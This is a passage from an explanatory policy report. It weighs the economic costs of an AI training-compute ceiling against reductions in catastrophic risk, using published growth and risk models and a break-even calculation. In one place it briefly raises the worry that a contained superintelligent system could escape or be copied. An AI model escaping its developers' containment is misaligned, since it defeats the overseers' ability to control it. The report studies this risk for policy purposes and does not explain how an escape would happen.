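- People live longer and draw pensions and health benefits for more years. In a highly disruptive scenario, there are 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036.
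- Income moves from wages to profits, which the United States taxes more lightly.
- People who lose their jobs need income support.
- Higher interest rates make the debt more expensive.
- An AI arms race increases defence spending.

If these effects offset at least half of the improvement, the net gain is at most about 2.5 per cent of GDP, which leaves a deficit of more than 4 per cent. A ceiling that prevented the whole boom would prevent those effects too, so the government would lose the net gain, up to about $1.2 trillion in 2036. If existing models could deliver half of the boom, it might lose half that amount. Harris and colleagues did not model a ceiling. They find that the growth rate affects the deficit far more than any other variable, so most of the uncertainty about AI's effect on growth carries over to its effect on the budget.

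The Budget Lab at Yale also doubts that AI will solve the debt problem. Its president, Natasha Sarin, described to Patterson a moderate case in which productivity grows by about 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 1.8 per cent over the past decade. That would resemble the internet boom, but the debt would still rise. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), debt levels off only in the lab's most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment.

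The budget is a poor guide to whether a ceiling is worthwhile, as the first of Brookings' five effects shows. If AI cures diseases, more people will live to collect their pensions, and the government will record those payments as a cost. A ceiling that delayed the cures would reduce that cost.

The tax revenue a government would lose under a ceiling also depends heavily on how it taxes wages and profits. As an invented example, suppose an economy pays 60 in wages and 40 in profits, and the government taxes wages at 25 per cent and profits at 15 per cent. It collects 21. AI then raises output by 10 per cent, but wages fall to 50 and profits rise to 60, so the government collects 21.5. A ceiling that prevented this would cost the country 10 in output but the government only 0.5 in tax. If the government taxed both at 21 per cent, it would lose 2.1.

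In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) therefore consider changing how capital is taxed and owned, as well as supporting workers who lose their jobs. Elmendorf, a former director of CBO, told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress addressing AI's effect on taxes and spending. Until it does, much of the revenue AI might bring the government will depend on tax rules that Congress wrote for an economy in which most income came from work.

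## How economists weigh growth against the risk of catastrophe

A government deciding whether a ceiling is worth 3 per cent of GDP needs to know the value of the fall in risk. Economists estimate that value by putting a price on the risk of death, as safety regulators routinely do. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use one of about that size.

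### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a chance d of killing everyone in each year that people use it. After T years:

Consumption: c = c₀ × e^(gT)

Chance of survival = e^(−dT)

To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and survivors then have the same consumption for ever. If u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consumption c, society should choose T to make e^(−dT) × u(c) as large as possible. Running the AI a little longer gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption, and loses d × u(c). So it pays to continue as long as

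u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6.

Jones sets g, the annual growth from AI, at 10 per cent and d, the risk of catastrophe from each year of AI, at 1 per cent, and says that the values for d are made up. Another year of AI then raises consumption by 10 per cent in every later year, a gain of 0.10 of a year's consumption in each. Living through each of those years is worth 6 times a year's consumption, so a 1 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 0.06. The gain exceeds the loss, so people should continue. If d is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 0.12 and they should stop immediately.

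Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so even with d at 1 per cent they should stop once the ratio reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the parameter economists use to describe how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Value of an extra dollar after consumption doubles | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
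| 2 | A quarter | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | An eighth | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, the ratio is 6 + ln c when γ is 1 and 7c − 1 when γ is 2. To bring the ratio to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, in the first case, but only by a factor of 11/7, or about 1.6, in the second. This small change in γ therefore lowers the chance of extinction that people should accept from 1 in 3 to 1 in 25.

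Jones points out that rich and poor people should disagree about such gambles. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a ratio of 2.5 and would run the AI for a while even at a yearly risk of 2 per cent. Someone who consumes twice the average has a ratio of 13 and would refuse even at 1 per cent. A global ceiling that suits Americans might therefore be too strict for most of the world, if poor countries would share in the growth.

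The rule extends easily to raising a training-compute ceiling, though Jones doesn't discuss one. At today's value of life, the extra growth has to be at least six times the extra yearly risk of extinction. A tenfold rise that added half a percentage point to growth would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,200, to the yearly risk.

The simple model overstates the case for AI in one respect, because in it consumption never grows again once people stop using AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds growth from other sources, so people lose less by stopping and the case for accepting a high risk is weaker. Houlden also allows for pauses during which AI becomes safer. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases where the original results had not shown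 a pause.

### When AI also saves lives

In Jones's other model, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year if AI is not adopted. Adopting it is a single gamble that either kills everyone at once or delivers much faster growth, perhaps with half the death rate. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
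|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unlimited consumption adds little to well-being in the lower rows. With γ at 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would raise well-being by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of that gain anyway.

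Unlike higher incomes, longer lives are measured in the same units as the risk of extinction. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year in addition to the chance of dying. At today's death rate, a constant stream of well-being is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of it now. If AI halved the death rate, the stream would be worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. A 75 per cent chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so people should accept up to a 25 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for the longer lives, even if AI did nothing for their incomes.

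Caring more about the future makes both results more extreme. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption (with γ at 2) falls from 7 to 3 per cent if AI doesn't reduce deaths, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if it does. Jones counts a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, which implies a lower acceptable risk than the table shows.

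This is the strongest economic argument against a ceiling, and it depends on medicine far more than on GDP. But it assumes that people can halve the death rate only by taking the gamble. Existing models would remain available under a ceiling, so the relevant number is how many more deaths the forbidden models would prevent than existing ones.

### What to spend on reducing the risk

Two years later, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asked how much a country should spend to make AI safer, assuming that companies will build it anyway. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than US GDP per head of about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

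The value of avoiding a risk is only an upper limit on spending, because money may not buy much safety. Jones's central case assumes a 1 per cent chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He finds it best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9 per cent, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5 per cent, if future generations are given a little weight.

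Jones also ran 10 million simulations with uncertain inputs. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it, and at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of them. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum at 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and suggested a tax on AI chips to help pay for safety research.

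The central estimate is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP, yet Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety in the central case, so the best amount to spend is zero.

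The argument could still be right, but it depends on a higher risk. If the risk over the decade were 5 per cent, at the low end of AI researchers' median estimates, the first dollar spent would buy safety worth $2.10, and the corrected calculation would support spending about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

None of these figures depends on concern for people who don't exist yet. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They also think democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of distant generations, since doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

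### Waiting to learn how dangerous it is

Jones treats the risk as known. If people will learn more about it over time, they have another reason to go slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

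In their numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have switched are then stuck. Every quiet year is good news. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. A sector should switch when

Gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

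Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the potential damage is large, people should adopt a technology later if it improves faster, though the reverse seems more natural. The table shows an example for a sector where a disaster would do damage worth three times what the new technology produces, and where 40 years have passed safely. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Amounts are multiples of the old technology's yearly output.

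| Growth of the new technology | Gain from switching this year | Expected loss | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 0.27 | 0.19 | Switch |
| 3.8% | 1.05 | 1.72 | Wait |

The better technology offers four times the gain but nine times the expected loss, because the damage grows with its capabilities. For the whole economy, full adoption should take about 40 years at 2.6 per cent growth and almost 60 at 3.8 per cent.

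Much of this comes from the discount rate. When damage grows at 3.8 per cent and people discount it at 4 per cent, damage a century away counts for nearly as much as damage now. If growth reached 4 per cent, the total would be infinite, so the model can't be used for growth like the 5.8 per cent in Sytsma's Agent World without a higher discount rate. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

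Acemoglu and Lensman also explain that companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They propose taxing its use at different rates in different sectors, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record. A training-compute ceiling does almost the reverse, because it forbids larger models in every sector but doesn't restrict where existing ones are used. Such taxes and bans suit harms that come from how people use a model, such as disinformation, but they would be little help if a model could cause a catastrophe before anyone used it in a particular sector.

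Their case for delay also depends on people learning about harms simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about them only by using AI, and learn sooner the more they use it. Suppose a year of AI is worth 1 if it is harmless, does damage of 4 if it isn't, and next year counts for 90 per cent as much as this one. Someone who couldn't learn about harms should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below 25 per cent. If adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and is easy to reverse, it is worth trying at up to 39 per cent. If adoption is impossible to reverse, full adoption makes sense only below 15 per cent.

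Gans is considering harms such as job losses and cyberattacks, which governments can respond to after they happen. Extinction is one of the irreversible cases. Still, he identifies a real problem for a ceiling, because people may learn little by waiting if nobody is allowed to train the models in question. That favours combining a ceiling with active safety research and a few supervised exceptions over simply waiting.

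### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom's argument that delay leads to more deaths came up earlier as an objection to a low ceiling. He uses his full model to work out when to launch superintelligence, given that safety research makes it less dangerous each year.

A simplified version shows how it works. With 40 years left on average, as before, and a constant death rate, 1 in 40 people dies during each year of waiting and loses the chance of a 1,400-year life. If x is again the chance that a launch would kill everyone, another year of waiting helps only if

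Yearly fall in x > 2.5% × (1 − x)

This ignores the year of ordinary life people get while they wait, which is tiny compared with 1,400 years. Suppose x starts at 50 per cent.

| How fast safety research reduces the risk | Risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its level each year | 71% | None |
| By 10% | 19% | About 9 years |
| By 50% | 3.5% | About 4 years |

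The longest delays come when progress on safety is moderate, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is fast. Bostrom finds that these delays get longer if people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the highest risk worth accepting in a choice between launching advanced AI now and never launching it falls from 97 to 44 per cent. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as it is now, that figure would be 72 per cent.

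For a ceiling, the timing of the delay matters most. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes available, since researchers can then study the system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On that view, a ceiling at 10^24 FLOP puts the delay at the wrong time, before the system exists.

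This plan works only if developers can safely contain a dangerous system while they study it. Supporters of a low ceiling say developers can't, because someone could steal or copy the system, or it could escape. If these supporters are right, a pause should come before such a system exists.

Another reply is that the model leaves out most of what people care about. Many people would give up some chance of a very long life to make sure that their children survive or that humanity continues. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom agreed that the model doesn't reflect the view he would endorse overall, but defended it as one component of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent.

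Bostrom says the model alone doesn't support any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push research into military programmes, require oppressive enforcement or turn into a permanent ban. Most of these are reasons to design a pause carefully. A permanent ban is a harder problem, because it would deprive existing people of the benefits Bostrom counts, and no government can bind its successors to lift a ceiling.

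### Two models from October 2026

Gan's two papers, cited earlier for their risk estimates, also suggest what kind of limit to choose. Both assume an 18-month period of rapid progress, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if progress continues at full speed.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a regulator who wants to promise that the combined risk from three companies will never exceed about 5 per cent a month, and that no advance will arrive more than a year late. Without safety research, the risk would be about 57 times that limit by the end of the period. Bringing it down to the limit would take 5.8 halvings. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay, and so cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive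 as Gan assumes.

That is the minimum, because someone also has to develop the AI. Gan's practical plan is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then resume development on the original schedule. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the companies can keep to the schedule with an eighth of their chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service.

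A training-compute ceiling fixes what developers may do but, unlike a limit on monthly risk, leaves the level of danger uncertain. If safety research turned out to be unproductive, a two-year ceiling would still end after two years, while a limit on risk would keep developers waiting for an unknown length of time. The ceiling's great practical advantage is that inspectors can count FLOP, whereas nobody knows how to measure a monthly chance of catastrophe.

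The growth of safety knowledge during a pause also depends heavily on how companies use their spare chips. In Gan's model, it grows at half its usual speed if they use all of the chips to serve customers, and at 2.16 times its usual speed if they move them from capability research to safety research. A ceiling that only forbids large training runs would let companies use the chips to serve customers, which would earn them more.

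Gan also tests Bostrom's idea of pausing late. In the main scenario, a one-year pause works best at the start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early on becomes obsolete, the best time to pause is month 9. Even then, pausing early is only slightly worse, leaving a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe rather than 27 per cent.

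*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* is about whether the chips for safety research should come from customers or from research that makes AI more capable. Slowing capability research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when the research is finished. Gan finds that taking chips from customers does less harm if they will get more than 63.5 per cent of all computing after capability research ends. Otherwise, companies should slow capability research as well.

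With a modest budget, taking chips only from customers comes within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested. This counts against using a ceiling to free chips for safety, since a ceiling slows capability research and spares customers. But the conclusion reverses if capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of a company's chips, because a small cut to that research then causes little delay. Judging by Gan's figures for one leading developer, this may be the more realistic case.

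### A break-even calculation

The same methods can show how much safer a ceiling has to make the world to justify its cost. Suppose it costs 1 per cent of GDP for ten years. The calculation uses Jones's figures and these assumptions:

- The economy is 1 per cent smaller in each of the ten years and then catches up completely.
- US GDP per head stays at $85,000, so each person loses $850 a year.
- If the catastrophe happens, it kills everyone at the end of the ten years.
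- The average person has 40 years left now and will have 30 then, so the value of a life falls from $10 million to $7.5 million.
- People discount the future by 1 per cent a year.
- Only Americans alive now count, and the ceiling has no other effect on anyone's health or safety.

Ten yearly losses of $850 are worth about $8,130 today. A life worth $7.5 million in ten years' time is worth about $6.78 million today. The fall in risk that balances the two is

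$8,130 / $6,780,000 = 0.12%

So the ceiling is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe over the decade by more than 0.12 percentage points, or about 1 in 830. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Break-even fall in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| A life is worth $5 million now | 0.24 |
| Future generations count for twice as much as people alive now | 0.04 |
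| The economy stays 1% smaller for 40 years | 0.41 |
| The loss grows by a point a year to 10%, then ends | 0.65 |
| The loss grows to 10% and stays there until year 40 | 3.6 |
| The ceiling also raises the yearly death rate by 0.01 points | 0.25 |

To be worthwhile, a ceiling that slowed growth by one percentage point a year for a decade, with the lost growth never made up, would have to reduce the risk about 30 times as much as one that cost a steady 1 per cent of GDP for ten years. The last row reproduces Jones's finding about medicine. About 1 per cent of people die each year in his model, so raising that rate by 0.01 percentage points adds only one death for every hundred that would have occurred anyway, but it doubles the reduction in risk the ceiling must achieve.

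On these assumptions, if you believe there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe this decade, the ceiling is justified if it removes about a fortieth of that risk. At a chance of 0.1 per cent, it isn't justified even if it removes all of the risk.

The same calculation applies to raising the ceiling tenfold, from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. If the rise recovered a tenth of the loss, or 0.1 per cent of GDP a year, it would be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.012 percentage points (about 1 in 8,300) to the risk of catastrophe over the decade. If the larger models also prevented deaths, governments could accept more risk.
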